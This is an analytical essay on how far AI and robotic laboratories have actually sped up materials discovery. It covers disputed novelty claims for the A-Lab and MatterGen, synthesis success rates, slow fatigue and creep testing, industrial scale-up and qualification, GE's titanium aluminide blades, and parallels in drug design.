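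The laboratory identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a powder and produce a pattern of peaks at angles that depend on the crystal structure. In a method called Rietveld refinement, a program starts with a proposed structure, calculates the pattern it would give, and adjusts the details until the calculated and measured patterns match. A good match does not prove that the proposed structure is correct, because a different structure or a mixture of known compounds can give almost the same pattern.

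Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others went through the results one by one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) focused on 36 samples that the A-Lab had classed as successes because the target material made up more than half of the powder. They found at least one problem with 35 of them.

| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
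|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matches the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A known disordered compound exists, and nothing shows that the sample is ordered | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, shows how the critics reasoned. The predicted crystal had magnesium and nickel in separate places, which should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the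 second, as expected for an ordinary mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel, which is almost certainly what the robots had made.

Five other products had the structure of known lead and antimony compounds from the 1980s. They are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. People have lost and rediscovered it several times since, and the critics describe A-lab's work as the most recent rediscovery. X-rays could not have confirmed the predicted arrangement of atoms in some of these compounds, because elements such as tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost identically.

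Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, had replied to Palgrave's early criticisms in December 2023, agreeing that a human could do a better refinement but saying the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He later told Nature that the A-Lab "made the compounds that it claimed it made", without having recipes for them, and that chemists normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

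The correction came in January 2026, by the date given in Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. They also checked the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The corrected paper therefore reports 36 compounds from 57 targets, a success rate of 63%. (It is a coincidence that the critics also looked at 36 samples. The two sets are different.)

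The reanalysis deserves some weight because it was peer reviewed and the A-Lab team had the original measurements, while the critics reconstructed theirs from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive. But in the correction, the team answers the second and third questions and concedes much of the first. The 36 compounds are good evidence that a robot can work out how to make about two compounds a day without a recipe, but they do not show that it discovers two new materials a day.

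The original figure is still being repeated. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, reports 41 new compounds.

Software can help chemists check quickly whether a material is new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that measures how much two crystals differ. Within seconds, it found close matches in the experimental database for all 43 of the A-Lab's full and partial successes, including two with exactly the same composition. A close match shows a chemist which known material to compare with the compound, but does not prove that the compound was already known. The A-Lab's team now has its software flag ambiguous X-ray results for human review, according to Dairaghi.

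### MatterGen's one compound

Unlike GNoME, Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, starts with a property the user asks for, such as stiffness, and generates crystals that should have it. Microsoft trained it on about 608,000 stable structures and reported that its crystals were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those from earlier generative models, according to Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*. That comparison is between calculated crystals. To test the model in the laboratory, Microsoft's team had one of its crystals made, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen (TaCr₂O₆).

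The team reported that the real sample was a disordered version of the predicted structure. But Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was not new in any form. A disordered crystal with the same structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium has been in the literature since the early 1970s. It was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, but their check missed the match.

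Juelsholt also disputes what the sample was. The prediction called for one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, so tantalum should have made up 33% of the metal atoms. When he refitted Microsoft's X-ray data, he got 43%, which is closer to the known compound's 50%. He traces the difference to a setting in the original fit that treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible. He admits his own figure could be off too, because Microsoft did not describe the instrument in enough detail.

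The measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals. The known compound, from the 1970s, reaches 181, so it would have been a better choice for someone who wanted a stiff oxide of these metals. MatterGen had no stiffness data for that compound, but Juelsholt reasons that a model that had learned this family of oxides well should have generated it or something close to it.

One failure in one attempt is weak evidence about MatterGen's success rate. Juelsholt looked for other known compounds among its published predictions and found only some iron oxides, which Microsoft had already flagged as probable disordered crystals. If an expert has to inspect every crystal, as he recommends, how quickly useful predictions accumulate depends on how many experts are available. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports the same pattern in the A-Lab and MatterGen, and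 suggests treating an ordered crystal and its disordered parent as members of one family, so that software can look for both.

### From 32 million candidates to a battery

A battery electrolyte search by Microsoft and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory holds up better to checking. An electrolyte carries ions between a battery's electrodes, and a solid one could be safer than today's flammable liquids. In January 2024 the partners announced that they had started with more than 32 million candidates. Machine learning cut these to about half a million that might be stable. Further screening, including slower physics-based calculations, left 18 promising candidates with new compositions. The whole search took less than 80 hours on about a thousand virtual computers.

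The laboratory then made and tested the leading candidates, a series of chlorides containing yttrium, lithium and sodium, and built working prototype batteries. Microsoft said that the sodium could replace up to 70% of the lithium, and that getting from the search to a prototype took less than nine months. The 80 hours were about 1% of that time.

The series lies between two compounds that chemists already knew, one with only lithium and one with only sodium, so a critic could dispute its novelty, as Juelsholt did with MatterGen's oxide. But the mixture was meant to save lithium, which makes the exact proportions worth finding. People made the samples and measured how well they conducted. Their usefulness is still in doubt, because a working prototype is a long way from a battery that survives years of charging. A fair count for this project is one promising family of electrolytes, not 32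 million materials or even 18.

Smaller projects give a better idea of how often predictions succeed, because they report how many compounds the researchers tried to make. A team led by Joseph Montoya at the Toyota Research Institute used machine learning to screen oxides containing two other elements, at a computing cost of about $2.50 per compound identified. After removing candidates with rare or toxic elements, the team chose six to make and reported one new crystal. A Singapore-led group searched the same class in 2025 and found two. Dairaghi describes both projects. One success in six attempts is respectable and easier to use in a forecast than a count of predicted compounds that nobody has tried to make.

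A known compound can also fail the fourth question. Researchers at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology screened more than 8,000 porous crystals that chemists had already reported, and predicted in 2024 that more than 100 would bind carbon dioxide strongly enough to help capture it from the air. Berend Smit, a computational chemist in Lausanne, told Nature that the candidates were not viable for that purpose. The crystals had passed the second question before the search began, so the work's value depended entirely on the prediction, which Smit rejects.

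### The withdrawn MIT study

None of these projects shows whether a company that adopts AI discovers more than it would have otherwise. A paper posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to answer that question. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%.

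The paper was popular because it had a comparison group inside a real company, which the field lacked. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it in the press, and researchers discussed it widely before any journal had accepted it. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor, who could not resolve them and went to the university. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It cited privacy rules and did not publicly explain what was wrong.

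A forecaster should leave the MIT study out altogether rather than give it a lower weight, because data of unknown origin are no evidence for either the 44% increase in materials or the 17% increase in innovation. The gap between those two figures therefore can't support the view that gains shrink on the way to market. The study also shows why a public list of materials is useful. Critics could test GNoME's count within months because DeepMind had published the crystals, but nobody outside the unnamed company could look up any of the materials in the MIT study.

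Companies' reports about their own projects do not replace the MIT study. Khan describes how Dunia Innovations, a Berlin company with an automated laboratory, ran more than 2,500 tests of additives for supercapacitors, devices that store charge for quick release. Its best recipe held 45% more charge. That may well be a real improvement, but the company does not compare it with what its chemists would have found in the same time without AI. A proper replacement would need such a comparison, along with records that outsiders could inspect.

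### From samples to sales

A customer is the clearest proof that a material is useful, but most of the well-known AI results stop at a laboratory sample. In June 2024 Materials Nexus, a British company, announced a magnet without rare-earth elements that it had designed with AI, made and tested in three months. It called this 200 times faster than the traditional approach, which implies a baseline of 50 years, though neodymium magnets took only two years. Even with a sound baseline, the speedup would apply only to the early stages, because the announcement covered the work up to a tested material rather than the whole process.

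It is too early to expect many products. A material first predicted in November 2023 would normally reach the market between 2033 and 2043. If AI had halved that time, the first products would arrive between 2028 and 2033. Only a tenfold speedup from prediction to market would have put them on sale between late 2024 and late 2025. When DeepMind defended GNoME in Nature in October 2025, near the end of that period, it pointed to compounds that chemists had made in laboratories, not to products. This counts against a tenfold speedup for GNoME's crystals, but not against a halving of the time.

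## Finding which steps stayed slow

Past programmes made some calculations and experiments about a hundred times faster, but new materials still took years to reach customers. Most of that time goes into making samples, measuring them, moving production into a factory and qualifying the result. Each step is slow for different reasons, and AI can help with some of them far more than others.

### What "stable" means in a calculation

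A screen usually ranks candidates by their energy above the convex hull, which is the energy a compound could lose by splitting into others. Suppose elements A and B form two known compounds, A₃B and AB₃, and making them from the pure elements releases 0.30 and 0.20 electronvolts per atom, respectively. An equal mix of the two has the same composition as a new compound, AB, and making the mix releases an average of 0.25 electronvolts per atom. If DFT predicts that making AB would release only 0.22, then AB could lose another 0.03 electronvolts per atom by splitting into A₃B and AB₃, so its energy above the hull is 30 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. AB would lie on the hull if nothing of the same composition, including mixtures, had a lower energy.

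GNoME's count of stable crystals shrank when the list of competitors grew, and the same can happen with any hull. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026) explains that a hull contains only known phases, so a single missing compound can make a candidate look stable. Databases also give conflicting results. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) looked up 31 candidates that appear in more than one database. For 14 of them, one database put the candidate below the hull formed by its competitors and another put it above.

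A compound above the hull can still exist if it has no easy route to a lower energy, and chemists call such a compound metastable. Graphite has less energy than diamond at room pressure, for example, but diamonds do not turn into graphite on any human timescale. According to *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* (2018), about 34% of the known compositions it analyzed are metastable, and 26% of the metastable compounds that chemists have made lie more than 100 meV above the hull. Dallmann, Saha and Rosen (2026), in *Predicting the Thermodynamic Limits of Metal–Organic Framework Metastability*, calculated hulls for more than 20,000 porous crystals and related compounds. Their results support the idea that all metal–organic frameworks are metastable, in which case a screen that kept only stable compounds would reject them all.

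A large distance from the hull still suggests that a compound will be hard to make. *AI-enhanced discovery and accelerated synthesis of metal phosphosulfides* (2026) reports that chemists have made only 3% of the metal phosphosulfides that lie 50 to 100 meV above the hull. But distance is a poor way to choose between candidates whose distances are similar. In August 2025 the Materials Project listed 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull, and cristobalite, one of the most common real forms, was not among them. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues use this example in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) to show why laboratories need a better guide.

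Sun and David (2024) point out in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* that even a correct convex hull gives no guidance on the ingredients, temperatures or times needed to make a material. When a chemist bakes mixed powders, atoms have to diffuse from grain to grain, and whichever compound forms first may use up the ingredients before the target compound can form.

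### How often predicted compounds form

In *Beyond structure*, Lambard (2026) estimates that researchers have made under 2% of 50,000 predicted low-energy compounds. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so this figure doesn't show how often attempts fail. Tests with a recorded number of attempts are more informative, and their results vary enormously. In the table, the counts for Gautier's team come from Di Gianluca and colleagues, and those for Narayan's team come from Sun and David.

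| Team | What they tried to make | Attempts | Formed as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier | Compounds from one well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 |
| Narayan | Sulfides and selenides on the hull | 14 | 0 |
| Prein | Oxides that a model rated easy to make | 24 | 7 |
| Di Gianluca | Metallic compounds on or near the hull in public databases | 34 | 6 |

Gautier's team benefited from chemists' good intuitions about that family and from large margins. The team's six purest products lay at least 130 meV below the hull of their competitors, so an error of a few tens of meV in the calculation would not have mattered. The 130 meV figure is about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in Di Gianluca's test.

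Di Gianluca's team, at the University of Florida, melted the elements together with an electric arc. Besides the six successes, two samples had the right composition but a different crystal structure. Ten formed a disordered version of the predicted compound, or something the team could not distinguish from a disordered version, and another formed an unrelated disordered mixture. Eleven separated into several compounds, and four gave patterns that nobody could identify. Only three of the 34 samples were ordered compounds not previously reported in any form, and all three contain platinum, which would limit their uses.

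The same team found an easily applied filter that would have avoided most of the wasted effort. It kept candidates that lay below the hull in one database, had less than a 20% chance of being disordered according to a model, and would stay stable as their atoms vibrated. Eleven of the 34 passed, including all eight that formed with the right composition and an ordered structure. The filter would have raised the success rate from 24% to 73%, but the researchers designed it after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new candidates.

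Making a sample is no longer slow, at least for simple oxides. Prein's team chose 24 targets from 4.4 million calculated structures and finished all its experiments in three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be measured. Seven of the other 16 matched their targets, but Di Gianluca says six of those seven had been reported before. Lambard gives failure rates of 10 to 30% for robotic laboratories generally, and says that weighing powders, pressing pellets and loading furnaces remain harder to automate than handling liquids. The range of materials these laboratories can make is growing. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of the A-Lab inside a sealed glovebox, which can make compounds that air would ruin.

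### Choosing a recipe without a record of failures

Language models can already help choose synthesis recipes. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) baked eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions and measured the purity of each product. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol pairs of recipes for the same oxide and asked which would work better. It chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

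Most of this skill came from a rule of thumb about heat. When the researchers hid which oxide and ingredients were involved, accuracy fell only to 68%. When they hid the temperatures instead, it fell by about 14 percentage points. The model also used some chemistry, which mattered for an oxide that formed only at low temperature, where accuracy was 62% with the chemistry visible and 25% with it hidden. For two of the three oxides that nobody had made before, none of the 30 recipes gave a product that was even half pure, so even a perfect ranking would not have given the chemists a good recipe.

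Training a better model is hard because chemists rarely publish failures. One program for predicting whether a crystal can be made reached 98.6% accuracy, but van Tilborg and colleagues note that its 80,000 negative examples were structures picked by computer rather than failed syntheses. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that another program recognised 95% of 7,132 known materials at least 100 meV above the hull, but a program can recognise nearly every success by labelling too many materials synthesizable. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) reports a test on 679 generated structures more than 200 meV above the hull, where making even one would be exceptional. Three models rated between 39 and 66% of them as synthesizable.

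Human experts have the same trouble. Kim Jelfs, a chemist at Imperial College London, studies porous organic materials. In *What if materials predicted on a computer could be routinely realised*, she reports that only 15% of her team's automated reactions worked, even though the ingredients were available and specialists had expected success.

### Measuring what came out of the furnace

The A-Lab can now record an X-ray pattern in eight minutes, but people still have to interpret it. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set from 1,035 reactions the laboratory recently ran. Software proposed which compounds each powder contained. Two experts then graded the fit for each of the 1,351 scans, a third settled disagreements, and someone redid the analysis by hand wherever the software had chosen the wrong compounds. This was a sensible precaution after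 compounds were misidentified in 2023.

AI is taking over some of this work. Di Gianluca and colleagues had several versions of Anthropic's Claude fit X-ray patterns and search the literature, then checked the output and made the final choices themselves. Better software should make such checks quicker and may eventually make many unnecessary.

It cannot recover a signal that the instrument never recorded. Iron and cobalt are hard to tell apart with X-rays, as are tin and antimony. In two of the Florida samples, an orderly arrangement of the two metals would produce extra peaks at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. Ordered and disordered models fitted the data equally well. Researchers can tell the two metals apart with neutrons, but they have to apply for time at the reactors and large accelerators that produce them.

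X-ray diffraction also averages over many grains and mostly misses surfaces and rare defects, both of which can determine whether a material is useful. A catalyst works at its surface, many batteries fail in the thin layer where the electrode meets the electrolyte, and a metal part tends to crack at its worst flaw, which a small sample may not contain. Finding these problems takes microscopes, many samples, and tests of the whole part.

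### Tests that last for months

Some properties only appear with use, such as resistance to fatigue (cracking under repeated loads) and creep (slow stretching under a steady load, usually in heat). The table gives rough durations for typical tests and shows where testing under harsher conditions can give misleading results.

| Test | Time at ordinary conditions | How to shorten it | When the short test misleads |
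|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, 10 million quick loads at 50 a second | 2 days | Load the sample faster | Rust or heat does damage between loads |
| Fatigue, 10,000 loads held for two minutes each | 2 weeks | Use heavier loads | The holding time causes the damage |
| Creep over 100,000 hours of service | 11 years | Raise the temperature | The metal's internal structure changes in the extra heat |
| 1,000 battery cycles of six hours each | 8 months | Charge faster | Fast charging causes damage that slow charging does not |
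| A battery ageing for 15 years, mostly at rest | 15 years | Store it warm | Heat starts reactions that would not otherwise occur |

Creep shows how much time a good short cut can save. Since the 1950s engineers have used a rule named after Larson and Miller, in which

*T* × (20 + log₁₀ *t*)

stays constant for a given metal and load. Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *t* the number of hours until the metal breaks. If a part must last 100,000 hours at 600°C, or 873 kelvin, the constant is 873 × 25 = 21,825. At 700°C, or 973 kelvin, the same constant gives a life of about 270 hours. Eleven years of service become 11 days of testing.

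The rule holds only if the metal fails in the same way at both temperatures. If the particles that strengthen it dissolve at 700°C, the short test is a poor guide to how long the metal will last at 600°C. Engineers therefore run some much longer tests near the temperatures of real use. They have the most trouble when several kinds of damage interact. In *Materials for a Non-Steady-State World*, Robert Schafrik listed the combined effect of corrosion, fatigue and creep among the things models still needed to predict better, and warned that accelerated tests may not reproduce what happens in service.

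A slow test can end a project after years of good results. In the 1980s, engineers on the National Aerospace Plane, a proposed American hypersonic aircraft, favoured an alloy called alpha-2 titanium aluminide because it was strong and fairly easy to shape. Long tests in hot air later showed that it resisted oxidation no better than existing titanium alloys. Engineers added other metals to protect it, but these made it heavier and more expensive without helping much, and the alloy was never put to use. The National Research Council's *Materials Needs and R&D Strategy for Future Military Aerospace Propulsion Systems* (2011) recounts this history.

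Total test hours can also overstate how long testing has to take. GE's million hours of testing for the disk alloy René 65 covered 4,500 tests, so the average test lasted about nine days. With enough machines, GE could have run them all at once and finished in the time of the longest one. Software can shorten tests too, by predicting the final result from early data, as researchers already do for battery life. But the software must be trained on full-length tests of similar cells, and a new kind of battery has none.

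### From the flask to the factory

Heat is one reason a recipe can fail at a larger scale. Suppose a reaction gives off heat, and a company moves it from a one-litre flask to a 1,000-litre tank of the same shape. The tank produces 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times as much surface to lose it through, so it runs hotter unless engineers redesign it. Castings have a similar problem. The centre of an ingot ten times as thick takes about 100 times as long to cool, which gives the elements in an alloy more time to separate.

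Small losses also compound across production steps. If each of 20 steps gives 99% good output, 82% of the product survives all of them, but at 95% per step only 36% does. Industrial ingredients also bring new impurities, because manufacturers buying powder by the tonne choose a cheaper grade than laboratories use if it might work.

Materials developers usually don't own the equipment and raw materials they need. Calculations could not have shortened QuesTek's wait for a furnace or increased the world's supply of rhenium for GE's blades, though GE's models helped the company use less rhenium.

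Robots have begun to help with the first part of scale-up. An automated laboratory called Rainbow made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals and then increased production 30-fold, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). This is an advance on laboratories that only find a recipe. But going from a gram to a tonne would take about four such increases, and the later ones need industrial equipment.

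### Why customers want so many tests

Qualification takes a long time partly because establishing a metal's strength statistically requires many tests. The handbook's A-basis strength is a value that 99% of the metal should exceed, with 95% confidence. Suppose engineers test *n* bars and adopt the strength of the weakest. That figure is too high if every bar tested is stronger than the true 99% level. Each bar has a 99% chance of being stronger, so the probability that all of them are is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% only at 299 bars. A less strict value, which 90% of the metal should exceed, needs 29 bars at the same confidence.

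Engineers can test fewer bars if they know the general shape of the spread in strength. They still need metal from several production lots, because bars from one melt share its peculiarities. A steelmaker has little reason to pour ten lots of an alloy that nobody has ordered, and a cautious customer will not order it without the design values. QuesTek avoided this deadlock for M54 by predicting the values early, but only for trial parts.

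Customers also work to their own timetables. Schafrik wrote that a new product typically takes three to five years to develop and a new material about ten, which meant many materials were not ready in time. GE would consider only a mature material for a product that was about to enter full demonstration. An alloy that was a year late might have to wait for the next engine.

Such caution is reasonable for critical aircraft parts. Requirements for a whole engine are hard to translate into properties of a metal, and certification tests sometimes give unexpected results. AI can analyse the data and draft the paperwork, but someone still has to make the metal, break test bars and run the engine.

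### Gamma titanium aluminide at GE

GE's titanium aluminide turbine blades faced all of these difficulties. According to the National Research Council, the company had developed the alloy by about 1988. Engineers call it 48-2-2, after its percentages of aluminium, chromium and niobium. At room temperature it stretched about 2% before breaking, compared with less than 1% for rival alloys, and it needed no coating up to about 800°C. The first aircraft with these blades entered service in 2011, about 23 years after the alloy was developed.

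Suppliers were the first obstacle. GE wanted the alloy to contain 32 to 33.5% aluminium by weight, but the best practice of the time could control it only to within 3 percentage points either way, a range four times as wide. Two suppliers tried and failed to meet the specification. GE's engineers then found a heat treatment that gave the blades fairly uniform properties even though their aluminium content varied. This let them make full sets of blades for an engine test while another supplier worked on the melting, which it eventually got right.

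The engine test was short. In 1993 the blades went through 1,027 cycles in 286 hours, which is 12 days of continuous running, and by 1994 they had completed another 502 cycles. GE spent the next few years on design rules, welding and impact resistance, with help from NASA and the US Navy.

In 1997 GE considered the blades for a new version of its GE90 engine. The projected cost met its target, but GE left the blades out because it was unsure whether the weight saving would justify the real cost and whether its suppliers could keep to the engine's schedule. For the next seven years, GE's research continued only because of a Japanese government programme for supersonic engines. In 2004 GE chose the alloy for its GEnx engine, and the work started quickly because a supplier had 8,000 pounds of metal left over from the Japanese programme.

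GE spent about $40 million on 20 years of research, engine tests and certification, and more than $85 million on getting the blades into production. The National Research Council called the lack of an established industry to make the alloy the biggest obstacle. The caution did help make the blades reliable. By late 2014 they had run for 2.5 million hours without a failure, according to Schafrik. But good test results did not guarantee a customer. Allison, another engine maker, successfully tested its own titanium aluminide parts in demonstration engines, but by 2011 they had not gone into production.

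An ideal design program in 1988 would have saved GE almost no time, since it already had the recipe. A modest speedup in manufacturing could have saved a great deal. If the suppliers had been ready in 1997, the blades might have flown several years earlier. A year saved in development can therefore bring an alloy into service many years sooner if it makes the alloy ready for an earlier engine programme, but it makes no difference if the alloy still has to wait for the same one.

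### The missing data bank

Many researchers think AI has helped less with these steps because there is little data to train it on. Programs that predict protein shapes were trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures in a standard format. Materials science also has large public databases, but they consist mostly of calculated crystal structures and contain few synthesis recipes, failed experiments or measured properties.

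Building an equivalent would also be harder. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, while a steel's properties depend on its composition, each step of melting, forging and heat treatment, and the temperature and load at which they are measured. Two laboratories can follow the same recipe in different furnaces and get different results. Much of the best information on manufacturing belongs to companies that don't want to share it.

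Recipes taken from published papers are of limited use for training programs to recommend how to make materials. Wenhao Sun helped to extract 31,782 recipes for solid materials from the scientific literature, and he and David later described their shortcomings. Oxides made up 91.5% of them. When the team checked 100 paragraphs at random, 30 lacked a full set of ingredients and products. The recipes also reflected chemists' habits. Of 237 entries related to a well-known superconductor, 80% used barium carbonate, although a one-page article for chemistry teachers had claimed in 2001 that barium peroxide cut the work from 12 hours to four. A program trained on these recipes would learn to recommend the slower ingredient. The oddest recipes were still useful, because they gave the researchers an idea about how such reactions proceed, which they then confirmed by experiment.

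Automated laboratories could create the missing data. In a September 2026 talk abstract published by the Acceleration Consortium, Artem Mishchenko, who leads Google DeepMind's first experimental laboratory, argues for recording standardized results, including negative ones. The Precursor Genome is an early example. The A-Lab combined 46 common ingredients in all 1,035 possible pairs, and Walters and colleagues recorded the failed reactions as carefully as the successful ones.

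The next step would be to test combinations of three, and the same 46 ingredients make 15,180 of them. At 21 experiments a day, the A-Lab's rate in 2023, one laboratory would need about two years to try each combination once, or ten years to try each at five temperatures. Ten laboratories could do the tests at all five temperatures in a year. The project would be expensive, but nothing in the chemistry would prevent it.

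The reply is therefore convincing for simple powders but weaker for everything that comes later. Baking half a gram with a robot teaches researchers nothing about cooling a 12-ton ingot, and no laboratory can collect ten-year creep data in less than ten years without a shortcut. Lambard adds that a model should have to predict well on other laboratories' equipment, since its accuracy within one laboratory may not transfer.

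### Sorting the delays

The most direct way to find what limits a project is to go through its calendar and ask what the team was waiting for in each month. The table groups the possible answers.

| What limits the pace | Typical examples | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Choosing a composition or recipe; interpreting an X-ray pattern; finding design rules | The work would have moved on at once if someone had supplied the answer |
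| Equipment | Queues for furnaces; too few test machines; suppliers that cannot meet a specification | A second machine or a better supplier would have brought the date forward |
| Physical time | The longest creep or ageing test; the cooling of a large casting | More people, machines and money would have made no difference |
| Money or rules | Gaps between grants; required production lots; no customer willing to commit | A signature would have let the work start the next day |

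AI acts most directly on delays of the first kind. It can help with the others only indirectly, for example by making tests unnecessary or by giving a customer reason to commit sooner. When several limits apply at once, the team finishes sooner only if it deals with all of them. For example, a laboratory that needs both a grant and a furnace still has to wait for the furnace if the grant arrives early.

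It also matters whether a delay can be worked around. GE's aluminium problem looked like an equipment limit, since no supplier could melt the alloy accurately enough, but engineers got around it by devising the heat treatment, at least for long enough to test an engine. Much more capable AI might find many such workarounds, so a forecaster should not assume that every delay in the equipment row will stay there. From 1997 to 2004, though, GE had a tested blade and no engine to put it in, and a better idea about metallurgy would not have changed that.

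## Checking the pattern in drug design, aerodynamics and protein structure

The gap between fast calculations and slow products may be particular to materials, as furnace queues and creep tests are. To check, we can look at three other fields, where people promised that computers would design drugs, replace wind tunnels and work out the shapes of proteins. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, but they turned out differently enough to suggest what the outcome depends on.

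### Drugs designed by computer

In 1981 Fortune magazine ran a cover story on designing drugs by computer. As the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar described it in Scientific American's *The golden age of computational materials science?* (2013), the promise was that once hardware and software were good enough, researchers would enter how a drug behaves in the body and the computer would supply the answer. Jogalekar had heard about the article from older colleagues and could never find it online, so his account may exaggerate the promise. His account also includes no predicted speedup, so the promise can't be scored exactly.

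By 2013 computers could predict fairly well how a drug molecule sits inside the protein it acts on. Almost every drug project used some modelling, but laboratory chemists still did most of the work. Jogalekar wrote that the hardest questions were still those of the 1980s, such as how to account for the water around a protein, how to stop cells from expelling a drug, and how to predict a protein's folded shape.

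In drug design, the promise of the 1990s was combinatorial chemistry, the method that inspired Symyx. Drug companies bought machines that made synthesis much faster and could produce hundreds of thousands of compounds, often several to a test well. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe recalls someone seriously trying to persuade him that ordinary medicinal chemistry would disappear. But the new collections produced fewer hits than the older collections that company chemists had built up over the years. Many of the hits were false because the samples were impure, and the real ones were often molecules too large and awkward to develop. Chemists have since revived the idea, using DNA "barcodes" to identify each compound in a mixture and paying more attention to the size of the molecules.

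*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* (Scannell) provides the best measure of the whole process: how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves for every billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, that the industry spends on research. This figure fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Over the same period, DNA sequencing, compound screening and computational chemistry improved enormously, and some of these tools became thousands of times cheaper. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that computer chips keep improving at a steady rate.

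Scannell's figure measures cost rather than time, and the number of drugs approved each year did not fall. The industry's past successes also made its work harder. A drug works just as well after its patent expires but becomes much cheaper, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat it. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill over 90%, so companies have moved on to harder diseases. Nobody knows how far productivity would have fallen without computers, so the new tools may still have helped, but very large task speedups failed to make up for whatever was making drugs harder to develop.

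### Better tests or more candidates

Scannell blames much of the decline on the tests that companies use to decide which compounds to try in patients. These include cells in a dish and animals with a version of the disease. A test has high predictive validity if it ranks compounds in the same order as trials in patients would. He argues that predictive validity usually matters more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many compounds.

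A simple model shows why. Suppose a company tests *n* compounds and picks the one with the best result. If both the test results and the compounds' true quality follow a bell curve, then on average

quality of the pick = *r* × *m*(*n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the test and the results in patients, and *m*(*n*) is the highest value, on average, among *n* random draws from a bell curve. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The value of *m* is about 2.5 for 100 compounds but only 3.9 for 10,000, because extreme values are rare.

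| Compounds tested | Quality of the pick with a poor test (*r* = 0.4) | Quality of the pick with a good test (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Testing 100 times as many compounds improves the pick by about half, while doubling the correlation between test results and actual quality doubles the quality of the pick with the same number of compounds. These numbers are illustrative, and real drugs don't follow a bell curve so neatly. More candidates still help, especially with a good test.

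A good test tends to be needed less once it has led to good drugs. Testing antibiotics on infected animals predicted very well which ones would cure people, so companies found good antibiotics. These became cheap generics, which left little reason to look for more. The diseases that still lack good drugs, such as advanced Alzheimer's, tend to be ones with poor laboratory tests. Companies also have little incentive to improve the tests. They can patent a molecule, but once a better test has led to a successful trial, competitors can use what the trial revealed for free. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials. Companies had chosen them using laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

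The recovery since 2010 fits his explanation. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year and now approves roughly twice as many. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 approvals by 9 October, a pace of about 60 a year. Scannell attributes much of the rise to genetics, which has given researchers better tests for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. But the gain is smaller than it looks, because each new drug now suits fewer patients on average.

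No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Two are close to approval. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is in Phase III, the last round of trials before a drug can be approved. Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease plaque psoriasis, succeeded in two late-stage trials in December 2025. World Pharma Today reported that more than half of the patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and that Takeda planned to apply for approval in 2026.

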